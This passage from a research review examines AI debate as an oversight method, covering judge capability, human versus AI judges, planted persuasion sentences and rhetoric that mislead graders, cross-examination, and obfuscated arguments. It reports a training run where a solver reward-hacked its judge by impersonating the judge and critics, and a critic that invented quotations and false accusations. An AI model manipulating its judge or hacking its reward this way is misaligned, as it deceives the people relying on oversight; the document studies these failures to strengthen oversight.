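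The difference matters a great deal for a persuasion attack. The critic in these debates had no reason to lie, since the rules let it win by agreeing with a correct solution. If the judge mainly adopts the critic's opinion, an attacker in the critic's place could get wrong answers accepted just as easily. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 debate experiments with human judges, made a related objection in a comment on the write-up, saying that the format sounded less like adversarial debate than like a grader with extra scaffolding. He also worried that macro-F1 favored debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that the format was not adversarial, but replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three code and logic pairings.

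### How capable the judge must be

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a capability threshold, but they could not express that threshold as a single score. How well a judge solves the problems alone is a poor predictor of whether debate will help it. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone and gained a lot from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the coding problems alone and gained nothing. The rates aren't strictly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty, but a judge evidently doesn't need to be able to find an answer to check one.

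Their threshold has two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone, and the judge must try to verify the critic's claims. Both conditions held for the three pairings that gained on code and logic, and neither held for the other two. Because there were only five pairings and the conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The researchers recommend measuring both on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on a debate.

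Debate helps a stronger judge less. On code, replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B raised the judge's score from 0.661 to 0.801 when it saw the solution alone, but only from 0.833 to 0.837 after a full debate. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14 points to 3, because the stronger judge could find on its own most of what the critic had pointed out to the weaker one.

The instructions also affected how capable a judge appeared. In one debate, the proposer and critic rightly agreed that a program was correct, but the Qwen judge overruled them, citing a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevented. The researchers suspected that the instruction to provide an independent counterexample had encouraged the judge to invent one. When they removed it and three related instructions, the 35B judge's scores rose by about 8 points in both consultancy formats but barely changed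 in debate, halving debate's lead from 14 points to 7.

The same edit made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format. Part of the reason was that the software could read a verdict from fewer of its replies, with the share falling from over 99% to 87% in full debates. Instructions that work for one judge may therefore need retesting on another.

### Human judges and AI judges

Elasky and colleagues used only AI judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared AI judges with 507 people, who took part across five conditions. The debates covered 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for their assigned claims in three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges chose a claim and rated their confidence, then read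 the transcript and chose again. About half the people began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterward. Among people who heard from a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a significant change. The debate group started 10 points lower than the adviser group and below chance, so some of its gain might have occurred anyway. In a pooled sample of people who had read debates, judgments made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments.

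Eight AI models judged the same debates. The table gives results for the six with reported before-and-after figures from runs in which they were not told to hold any belief.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
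| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

The title describes the change in accuracy, not its level. After the debate, every AI judge in the table except Gemma was still far more accurate than the humans. These models probably had many of the facts already, so a debate could raise their accuracy only a little but lower it a lot. Gemma's accuracy could also fall, and it apparently couldn't resist false arguments. It did slightly worse than chance after reading one debater argue for the truth and another argue against it.

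To give the AI judges something to correct, the researchers also instructed some of them to hold a false general belief about the topic. Among these judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% afterward, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These numbers are hard to interpret because the judges were told both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise their view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that never changed its answer may have been following the first instruction.

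An earlier experiment was more favorable to AI judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to judge 121 factual claims about it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, using reference sources that the researchers supplied. The judges could ask questions between rounds, so they did more than review a transcript.

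Human accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

Rahman and colleagues' AI judges did about as well as people or better. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate. When it took on a human participant's demographic profile and COVID-19 beliefs, it reached 78.5% if the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% if they didn't. These are final accuracies, so they don't show whether the debate improved the judge's opinion. The small model Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7%, 19 points higher than with a single adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, the same model lost accuracy after debates. The two studies used different baselines and gave the debaters different materials. Rahman and colleagues'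 debaters could cite sources, and a judge gains more from evidence it lacks than from arguments about facts it already knows.

In both experiments, one debater was told to argue for a false claim, which is closer to an attack than Elasky and colleagues' willing critic is. But an equally capable opponent always defended the truth, and the judge knew that one of the two was wrong. After a successful attack on a collaborative debate, there may be no debater defending the truth.

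Combining the verdicts of several human judges helped. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the case after reading it did not improve accuracy further.

Discussion among AI judges could repeat the failure that a judge is supposed to correct. In one experiment, researchers formed panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructing some to hold true beliefs and others false ones. During discussion, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, they abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time.

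## Which manipulated arguments still mislead a judge who has read the whole transcript?

Researchers have tested which kinds of text lead a judge toward a wrong answer, mostly by changing how someone argues while keeping the facts the same. These experiments used single solutions, judged debates and training runs. None planted an attacker in a collaborative debate and then brought in a judge afterward, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong in that setting than of how often it would.

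### A confident falsehood beside a plain truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) gave a judge two short answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. One agent explained the correct answer neutrally. The other was told to defend a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without admitting any doubt. Asked whether sharks can get cancer, it replied that they absolutely cannot, because of their unique immune system. The judge read both answers in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Agarwal and Khanna ran the experiment with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and in each run a single model played all three roles.

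Let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the judge picks the false answer to question *i* and 0 if it picks the true one. The persuasion override rate over *N* questions is

POR = (1/*N*) Σ *o*ᵢ.

A second measure, the confidence-weighted rate, gives more weight to verdicts in which the judge was confident:

CW-POR = Σ *o*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ.

The confidence *c*ᵢ is the judge's stated rating divided by 5, multiplied by the probability the judge assigns to its preferred answer when it must name one of the two. A judge that states 4 out of 5 and puts 92% on its preferred answer has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

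Suppose a judge answers four questions and gets one wrong, so its plain override rate is 25%. If its confidence was 0.736 on the mistake and 0.4 on each correct verdict, the confidence-weighted rate is 0.736 / (0.736 + 1.2), or 38%. If its confidence was 0.4 on the mistake and 0.736 on each correct verdict, the weighted rate is 0.4 / (0.4 + 2.208), or 15%. The difference matters when a system sends uncertain verdicts to a human, because it would catch the mistake made at 0.4 confidence but miss the one made at 0.736.

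The length limit on both answers ranged from 30 to 300 words, and most of the judges had their lowest weighted rates at 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, the rate climbed again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. However, Phi-4 often stated high confidence even when it was wrong. Most models were misled more on ordinary questions than on those written to be tricky.

This contest put the correct answer at a disadvantage. The agent defending it could not argue forcefully and had no chance to reply, whereas a full transcript would at least include a rebuttal. The judge also never saw the two answers argued in the same style, so some of its mistakes may reflect misconceptions it already had.

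### Sentences planted in a wrong solution

A judge should give a mathematics solution the same score whether or not it contains a compliment. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges do this, using wrong solutions to problems from six mathematics tests. They had GPT-4o write the solutions and people check them. Then they added sentences based on seven persuasion techniques and asked 14 judges to score each solution from 0 to 5.

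The table covers the four judges reported in most detail (two Qwen models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). Each judge has six tests, which makes 24 cases per technique.

| Technique | What the planted sentence does | Cases in which the score rose | Average rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Mentions the writer's effort and hopes for a fair score in return | 23 of 24 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | Claims that the judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% |
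| Identity | Suggests that a model that values logic will naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | Claims that a mathematics expert checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | Claims that about 93% of people agree | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | Admits limitations but pleads difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% |

These counts treat any rise in the score, however small, as a success, so a sentence with no real effect would succeed in about 12 of 24 cases. By that standard, majority claims and pity did not help the attacker. The averages in the last column also leave out every case in which the score fell.

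The largest rise from a single technique was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised the average score GPT-3.5 gave wrong solutions on one test from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5. GPT-3.5's failure to notice the errors inflated the scores far more than the planted sentence did, since it was already giving those solutions 3.88 before anyone tried to persuade it.

GPT-4o was stricter, and the planted sentences lowered its average score in 28 of 42 cases. Claims of majority support lowered the score on all six tests. This is only partly reassuring for a post-debate judge, because after a successful attack on a collaborative debate, the transcript contains a real majority that the attacker can cite.

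Larger judges were not reliably safer. For example, Llama 3.1 70B gave in more often than the 8B version. Combining two techniques worked better than using one. On a test of simple word problems, the consistency appeal alone raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by 2.6%, while the consistency and identity appeals together raised it by 10.6%.

Asking the judge to compare two solutions did not remove the effect. When Hwang and colleagues added a consistency appeal to one solution in each pair, its share of wins rose from 36% to 42%. Nearly all of the gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%, so the appeal mostly swayed the judge when the two solutions seemed about equally good.

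They tried two defensive prompts on the same Qwen model. Telling it to ignore attempts at persuasion weakened some techniques, including appeals to consistency, but not appeals to identity or reciprocity. Telling it to reason step by step tended to make it easier to persuade, because it worked the persuasive language into its own justification. Amayuelas and colleagues also got mixed results when they warned debating agents about an adversary.

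### Rhetoric with an opponent present

Planted sentences face no opposition, but in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University tested manipulation in complete debates with human judges. The debates were about four detective stories with known culprits. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges read only the debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the debater who accused the real culprit.

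The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- In the anchoring version, the debater keeps returning to one fact from the opening and weighs all later evidence against it.
- In the fallacy version, it relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- In the jargon version, it describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms.
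- In the verbosity version, it makes a longer case with an additional reason and supporting facts.

They wrote two manipulated debates for each method on each side of each story. Adding one unmanipulated debate per story brought the total to 68, and each of 369 people judged one debate.

| Intervention | Shift toward the manipulated side, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
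| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four pooled | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift is statistically significant, but none of the individual interventions' shifts is. If people would otherwise split evenly between the two sides, a shift of 8.6 points means 58.6% choose a side when it uses the rhetoric and 41.4% choose it when its opponent does. Verbosity had the largest estimated shift, but it was also the least purely rhetorical intervention, because the longer speeches contained more evidence from the story. A sensible judge who hadn't read the story should give that evidence some weight.

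The researchers had six AI models judge every manipulated debate and its unmanipulated counterpart. They kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched toward the manipulated side and none switched away from it, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore probably overstate the effect of untested rhetoric. But an attacker could also test messages on AI judges and send only the ones that worked, so the selected debates may be a fair model of a careful attack.

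The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Nobody pointed out a fallacy or explained the jargon. Their experiment shows that an opposing case alone doesn't cancel the effect of rhetoric, but it didn't test how well an opponent that noticed the trick could expose it.

In the screening, AI judges could react very differently to the same text. Five of the six models picked the correct side in the unmanipulated debate about a missing school trophy, but none did in one version that added jargon to the wrong side. Gemini 3.1 Pro never changed its verdict in two of the other stories. It was right every time in one and wrong every time in the other, so a judge that ignores rhetoric can still be wrong about the evidence.

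The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but they named the side after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to call a side biased once they have rejected it. Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. The researchers suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, but they have not yet tested these.

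Human judges were also right more often when the side accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Speaking order may not explain the whole gap. That side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the comparison also reflects how hard each story was.

### Debaters trained against the judge

A person who writes manipulative arguments has to guess what will work on a judge, whereas training a model can reveal it through trial and error. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind trained a model to convince a weaker judge that its solutions to mathematics problems were correct. The judge, which stayed fixed throughout, voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favorable votes became the solver's reward. The team measured the solver's actual accuracy with an answer key that they kept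 out of the training.

With no opponent, the solver learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared some problems flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These impersonations appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

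The team then added a critic, which read the solution and argued that it was wrong. The critic was the same model in a second role, and its reward was the share of votes against the solver. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as correlated with the answer key as they were at the start. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not collapse afterward. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference ((74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63)). That share measures how much the critic helped in training and is not a recovery fraction for a persuasion attack.

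This critic, unlike the one in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, had an incentive to lie. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled about the wording of problems. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's votes, so a critic with an incentive to lie could still be useful to a judge that checked its claims.

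The critic was useful only under a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The team thinks debaters will learn to hack the judge unless something restricts them.

When the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic behaved worse. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and it easily swayed the judge. A quotation checker like the one Khan and colleagues built would catch the invented quotations but not the false accusations.

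Letting the solver write a rebuttal helped this weak judge. Its verdicts were most reliable with a critic and a rebuttal, less reliable with a critic but no rebuttal, and least reliable with neither. With the rebuttal, the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and a critic. The rebuttals also used capital letters and accused the critic, but the judge went back to examining the mathematics. With the stronger judge, adding a rebuttal brought no improvement.

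By contrast, rebuttals pushed the weakest judge in Elasky and colleagues' study toward approving wrong programs. A rebuttal is probably more useful when there are false accusations to answer.

Two other findings favor an attacker. When the team trained solvers on a fifth of the problems, one solver's skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than the mathematical skill of a solver trained on the answer key. The team suggests that a judge may have much the same weaknesses from one question to the next. If so, an attacker could reuse a trick that works. In a separate test, a critic trained with the answer key learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

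### Hiding names and swapping the order

Some countermeasures change what the judge sees. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) combines several of them in a system that uses debate to decide which of two AI answers is better. Advocates argue for each answer, and the system removes the sources of their arguments before anyone judges them. A judge scores the arguments on fixed criteria, then jurors read the anonymized transcript and vote independently.

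Anonymity stops a judge from trusting an argument because of the model or organization behind it, but an attacker can still claim authority in the message itself, as in the planted sentence about a mathematics expert. If the labels change with every message, the judge also can't see which debater changed its answer and when. Stable labels such as "Agent 1" avoid this problem. It is unclear how much anonymity helps, because the D3 experiments varied the number of jurors and their roles but did not compare named with anonymous speakers.

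Swapping the order of two answers can expose a judge's tendency to prefer whichever comes first or second. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four AI models compare pairs of answers in both orders. On one set of questions, 18 to 23% of verdicts changed with the order, depending on the model. A system can run the judge once in each order and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the judge can't decide.

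Swapping the order is harder with a debate than with two separate answers, because if the debaters take turns, moving the second speech ahead of the first puts a reply before the argument it answers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoided this by having both debaters write at the same time in each round, then swapping their arguments within the round. Swapping does not weaken an argument that is equally persuasive in both positions.

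### Scoring arguments by a rubric

A fixed rubric specifies which qualities to score, so the judge is less free to reward whatever impressed it. The D3 judge gives up to 20 points for each of six qualities: relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, strength of reasoning and response to the opponent. A false argument that loses eight points on accuracy can make them up by gaining two points on each of four other qualities, and a fluent attacker is likely to do well on clarity and depth. In D3, the jurors make the decision, while the total score guides the advocates and breaks ties.

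The Brown experiment shows that even deliberate fallacies can pass a rubric. Before using a debate, Liu and colleagues had an AI judge rate both sides on six qualities, including evidence and argumentation, and required each side to score at least 27 out of 30. They regenerated any debate that failed at first, and every debate eventually passed, including the 16 in which one side argued by fallacy. A rubric for finding the right answer should therefore require specific errors to be identified, as Elasky and colleagues did when they required an input on which the program fails.

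### Adding more judges

Several judges should make fewer mistakes than one if their mistakes differ. In D3, a single juror agreed with human preferences 72.5% of the time on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. Five jurors voting together agreed 81.3% of the time, and 85.1% when each had a role such as ethics professor or business owner. The panel's verdict also stayed the same more often when the order was swapped, in 90.1% of cases without roles and 94.8% with them, compared with 81.7% for the single juror.

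All five jurors were copies of one model. If they had been equally accurate on every question and had made their mistakes independently, a majority would have been right 86.8% of the time, not 81.3%, so they evidently shared some mistakes. Harrasse and colleagues did not test an attacker, but an argument that exploits a weakness of the underlying model could sway all five jurors at once. The jurors' roles improved accuracy by 0.5 points on coding, mathematics and factual questions, compared with 5.7 points on subjective ones. Persuasion attacks usually concern questions with a right answer, where the smaller gain applies.

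Discussion among judges can also make their verdicts less stable. Ma and colleagues had a judge give a verdict and then discuss it with a critic encouraged to disagree. They measured how often the final verdict stayed the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the answers' order, lengthening one answer or adding a claim that most people preferred one. Verdicts became less consistent after one round of discussion and did not recover in the next two. When DeepSeek-V3 debated itself, for example, its consistency under order swaps fell from 82% to about 72%.

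Consistency is an imperfect measure of bias because two runs can diverge by chance, and a longer discussion or a critic that tries to disagree makes this more likely. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) addresses a related problem in tests that challenge a judge after its verdict. Some challenges argue against the verdict, and some name a preferred answer regardless of what the judge chose, which helps to distinguish a judge that reverses itself under any pressure from one that an attacker can steer.

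*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests three plausible reasons why discussion among judges would hurt. A judge that argues well may prevail over one that is right, an early argument may influence how the judges interpret everything that follows, and repetition may make the useful points harder to notice.

Several judges can also decide separately, with one more model reading their verdicts. Ma and colleagues found this about as consistent as a single judge, with an overall loss of no more than about 2% in most cases. It worked better with more judges. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading those of four models, its consistency under order swaps rose from 79% to 85% on one of the two question sets. A critic designed to be unaffected by order helped the debating judges even more. After three rounds, GPT-4o-mini was consistent 65% of the time when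 the critic was a copy of itself and 83% of the time with the unbiased critic.

The evidence that panels improve accuracy is weaker for AI judges than for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested groups of three to seven AI judges, with and without discussion. No arrangement significantly improved accuracy, and adding judges didn't help. The gains in D3 came from a different task, predicting which answer people prefer. A panel can get better at that without getting better at spotting a false claim.

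## Why should questioning the debaters expose a false argument?

A transcript contains only what the debaters chose to write, but a judge can ask about what they left out. The case for questioning has three premises. First, a debater defending a falsehood must keep its story consistent under unexpected questions. Second, a debater telling the truth has an easier job, because true statements about the same facts cannot contradict one another. Third, a judge can recognize a contradiction even if it could not have found the right answer itself.

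The support for this argument is indirect and comes from complexity theory, the mathematical study of how much computation it takes to solve a problem, and from debates between people. Neither involved a persuasion attack on a group of agents.

Unexpected questions are a problem only for a debater that has to commit to an answer. In the price debate, Agent 4 may not have prepared for a question about how many dollars the cut takes off the price. But if it can see the earlier discussion, it can fit its answer to what it has already said, or avoid answering. A reply is more revealing when the debater doesn't know what the judge will compare it with.

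Although true statements are consistent with each other, an honest debater can still contradict itself by making a slip or using words loosely. A language model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. If an honest model gives a stray answer 5% of the time and a judge asks ten copies the same question, the chance of at least one stray answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. One stray answer in ten is therefore weak evidence of lying.

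Recognizing a contradiction also takes some ability. To see that "the price before the cut is $120" and "the 20 percent cut removes $20" are inconsistent, a reader must be able to work out 20 percent of 120. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Gemma-3-4B did slightly worse than chance after reading both sides, so it might well miss contradictions too.

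A judge can't tell from a contradiction alone, even a clear one, which of the two statements is false or what the right answer is. Discrediting one debater favors the other in a judged debate between two answers, but in a collaborative debate with four options, catching an attacker who argued for A leaves B, C and D open.

### How ambiguity led to cross-examination

Cross-examination grew out of debates in which ordinary questioning had failed. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (*Writeup*, 2020) ran these debates between people in the second half of 2019, using puzzles from a physics book. One puzzle was to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most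 ten minutes of reading.

The early debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a question. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. When one was asked whether its answer would still hold if the density of the ice varied, it asked what "the density varying" meant and then asked a question of its own.

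The team responded with a stricter format. Each debater supported its position with two to four short claims, and the next round addressed one disputed claim. The new format limited each argument to 250 characters, which left little room to define terms, and dishonest debaters took advantage of that.

In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and trapped air together, or the ice alone. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills only if the total displacement increases, which it doesn't. The debater could say it meant the ice alone if the opponent challenged the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together if the opponent challenged the claim about spilling. The judge could not just punish vagueness,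 because the honest debater had the same 250-character limit and was often vague too.

The remedy was to ask an earlier version of the debater what it had meant:

1. The questioner picks something the other debater wrote and writes a question about it in at most 200 characters.
2. The system copies that debater as it was just after it wrote the passage.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. It has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tell which meaning would now be convenient.
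4. The questioner may repeat the question a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which reply to use.
5. The question and the chosen reply go into the transcript in place of an argument from the questioner.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copies say it means the ice alone, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If they say it includes the air, the honest debater can point out that the air escapes and does not sink. If the copies disagree or refuse to answer, the honest debater can show the judge the conflicting replies or the refusal.

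So questioning may not produce a contradiction. A debater that answers consistently has committed itself to a definite claim, but someone still has to find the flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues gave this task to the opponent, which they assumed is a copy of the same model and can predict the other debater's answers. A judge working alone after the debate doesn't have that help, so it might do better to let an agent that still disagrees with the majority suggest the questions.

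Letting the questioner choose which of ten replies to show is also risky, because a dishonest questioner could show an honest debater's one stray answer. A judge that sees all ten is harder to fool.

### The guessing problem

Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed a substitute with two teams of two. Suppose debater A suspects that debater B has changed its story to suit the current state of the debate. B's partner, who has been out of the room, reads the debate only up to the disputed passage and answers A's question. A's partner then reads the whole debate and the answers from B and B's partner, and guesses which is which. If the guess is right, A's team wins. The idea was that the guesser could spot an answer tailored to what came later in the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version.

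Commenters found a flaw. A partner who guesses at random is right half the time, so a team with a 30% chance of persuading the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50% by making a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. One person replied that the flaw was fatal and proposed removing the guess. Instead, A would ask a yes-or-no question and win outright if B and B's partner gave different answers. A baseless challenge would then succeed only if two honest teammates happened to disagree.

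Commenters noticed weaknesses in that version too. A could ask something so obscure that honest teammates would probably disagree about it, and dishonest teammates could agree to say yes to everything. One commenter suggested randomly reversing the question's wording for one of the two teammates, so that "yes" would no longer always be the matching answer. Another pointed out that the human guesser had been useful because a person can tell that "dog" and "canine" are the same answer.

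The system can make real copies of AI debaters, so nobody has to guess. But the judge must still decide whether two differently worded replies really conflict, and an attacker can exploit a judge that treats every difference as a lie.

Barnes and colleagues also suspected that cross-examination creates a game with no stable solution for training to reach. It rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies, even though the opponent may also be a copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but cannot coordinate in secret. This problem matters less for a judge that questions debaters without training them.

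### One faulty step in a million

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a theorem about debate with cross-examination. Unlike in an ordinary debate, the debaters and the judge may question independent copies of either debater, which cannot communicate with one another, and the judge may read only selected parts of the transcript.

The theorem is about yes-or-no questions that a fixed set of instructions can settle in *T* steps. A step may call for a human judgment about a piece of text of length *l*. Debater A claims that the answer is yes, and debater B disputes it. For every such question, there is a debate protocol with costs

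(O(*T* log *T*), O(*l* log *T*), O(1)).

The first quantity is the computing time each honest debater needs, the second is the judge's computing time, and the third is the number of human judgments the judge must obtain. O(...) means that a quantity grows no faster than a fixed multiple of the expression in parentheses, so a quantity that is O(1) does not grow with *T*. The debater arguing for the correct answer always wins if it follows the protocol, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

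In this protocol, A writes down the result of every step of the computation. B names one step that it claims is wrong, along with the earlier results that the step depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks whether the step follows. No step will fail this check if A computed everything correctly. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must fail, because a record in which every step followed from the earlier ones would end in the right answer. B can find the faulty step by redoing the computation.

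Suppose the debaters are asked whether a million payments add up to more than $12 million. A says they do and writes down the running total after each payment. Before payment 437,218, the total is $5,204,310. The payment is $85, so the new total should be $5,204,395, but A writes $5,204,495. A adds every later payment correctly and finishes at $12,000,060, when the true total is $11,999,960. B also adds up the payments, finds that A's total first differs from its own at step 437,218, and points the judge to that step. The judge looks up the previous total, the payment and A's new total, does one addition, and rejects A's claim without checking the other 999,999 steps.

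B must name the exact step where A made the error. A's total after payment 900,000 is also wrong, but it follows correctly from the previous total, so a judge that checked that step would find no mistake in it.

The logarithm in the theorem comes from the number of binary digits needed to name one step. Naming one step in a million takes 20, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact count of the bits a judge must read when the computation is a circuit of simple two-input logic gates. For *s* gates, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough. With a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to learn which gate B disputes, one for the output A claimed and two for the gate's inputs.

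This protocol combines questioning the debaters with selective transcript review. A had to write down its total for step 437,218 before it knew which step B would dispute. An isolated copy of A, asked for the total at that step, also answers without seeing B's objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such a copy can be made by querying the same model with the earlier debate messages removed from its context. The judge can therefore look up an entry in a stored record or have a copy produce it. The advantage of the stored record is that it cannot change between readings.

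They also prove a version without cross-examination, in which A states what the computation's memory contains halfway through and B says which half contains the error. Repeating this about 20 times narrows a million steps down to one. But the judge has to read the entire memory each time, so its work grows with the size of the memory instead of the length of a single query. The difference is trivial for the running total but could be enormous for a program that keeps a large database in memory.

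A fixed number of human judgments can still be large. The theorem above assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. For judgments that vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a version in which A states a probability for each step and the judge samples human opinions on the step B disputes. The number of opinions needed depends on *K*, which limits how far errors in the individual probabilities can shift the probability of the final answer. The judge takes 192*d*² ln 100 samples, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. If *K* is 1, that is almost 20 million opinions about a single step. The proof shows that this number need not grow with the length of the computation, but it doesn't show that collecting so many opinions is practical.

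This protocol would work against a persuasion attack only if the claim can be written out in checkable steps and a debater is willing and able to find the bad step. If no agent still disagrees with the attacker, the system might have to bring in a new model to play B.

### When nobody can find the flaw

B could redo a million additions, but some arguments are too hard for either debater to check. Elizabeth Barnes found one while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, and the honest side could not say what was wrong with it.

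Barnes and Christiano (2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument is large and has only a few false steps. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false.

The simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number set as a code-breaking challenge. The honest debater can use a known test to show that it is not prime. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent that could reliably identify a false one could also factor RSA-2048, which is far beyond what anyone is known to be able to do.

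The trick also works in plain logic. To defend a false claim *F*, a dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If *A* is false, it's the first, and if *A* is true, it's the second, because a true statement cannot imply a false one. The debater can defend each assertion by splitting it in the same way. 20 rounds of splitting produce about a million assertions, only one of which is false. A judge that checks 1,000 of them at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

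Cross-examination does not help when a debater cannot locate the flaw in its own argument, because the debater is not concealing anything and its copies can all give the same sincere answers.

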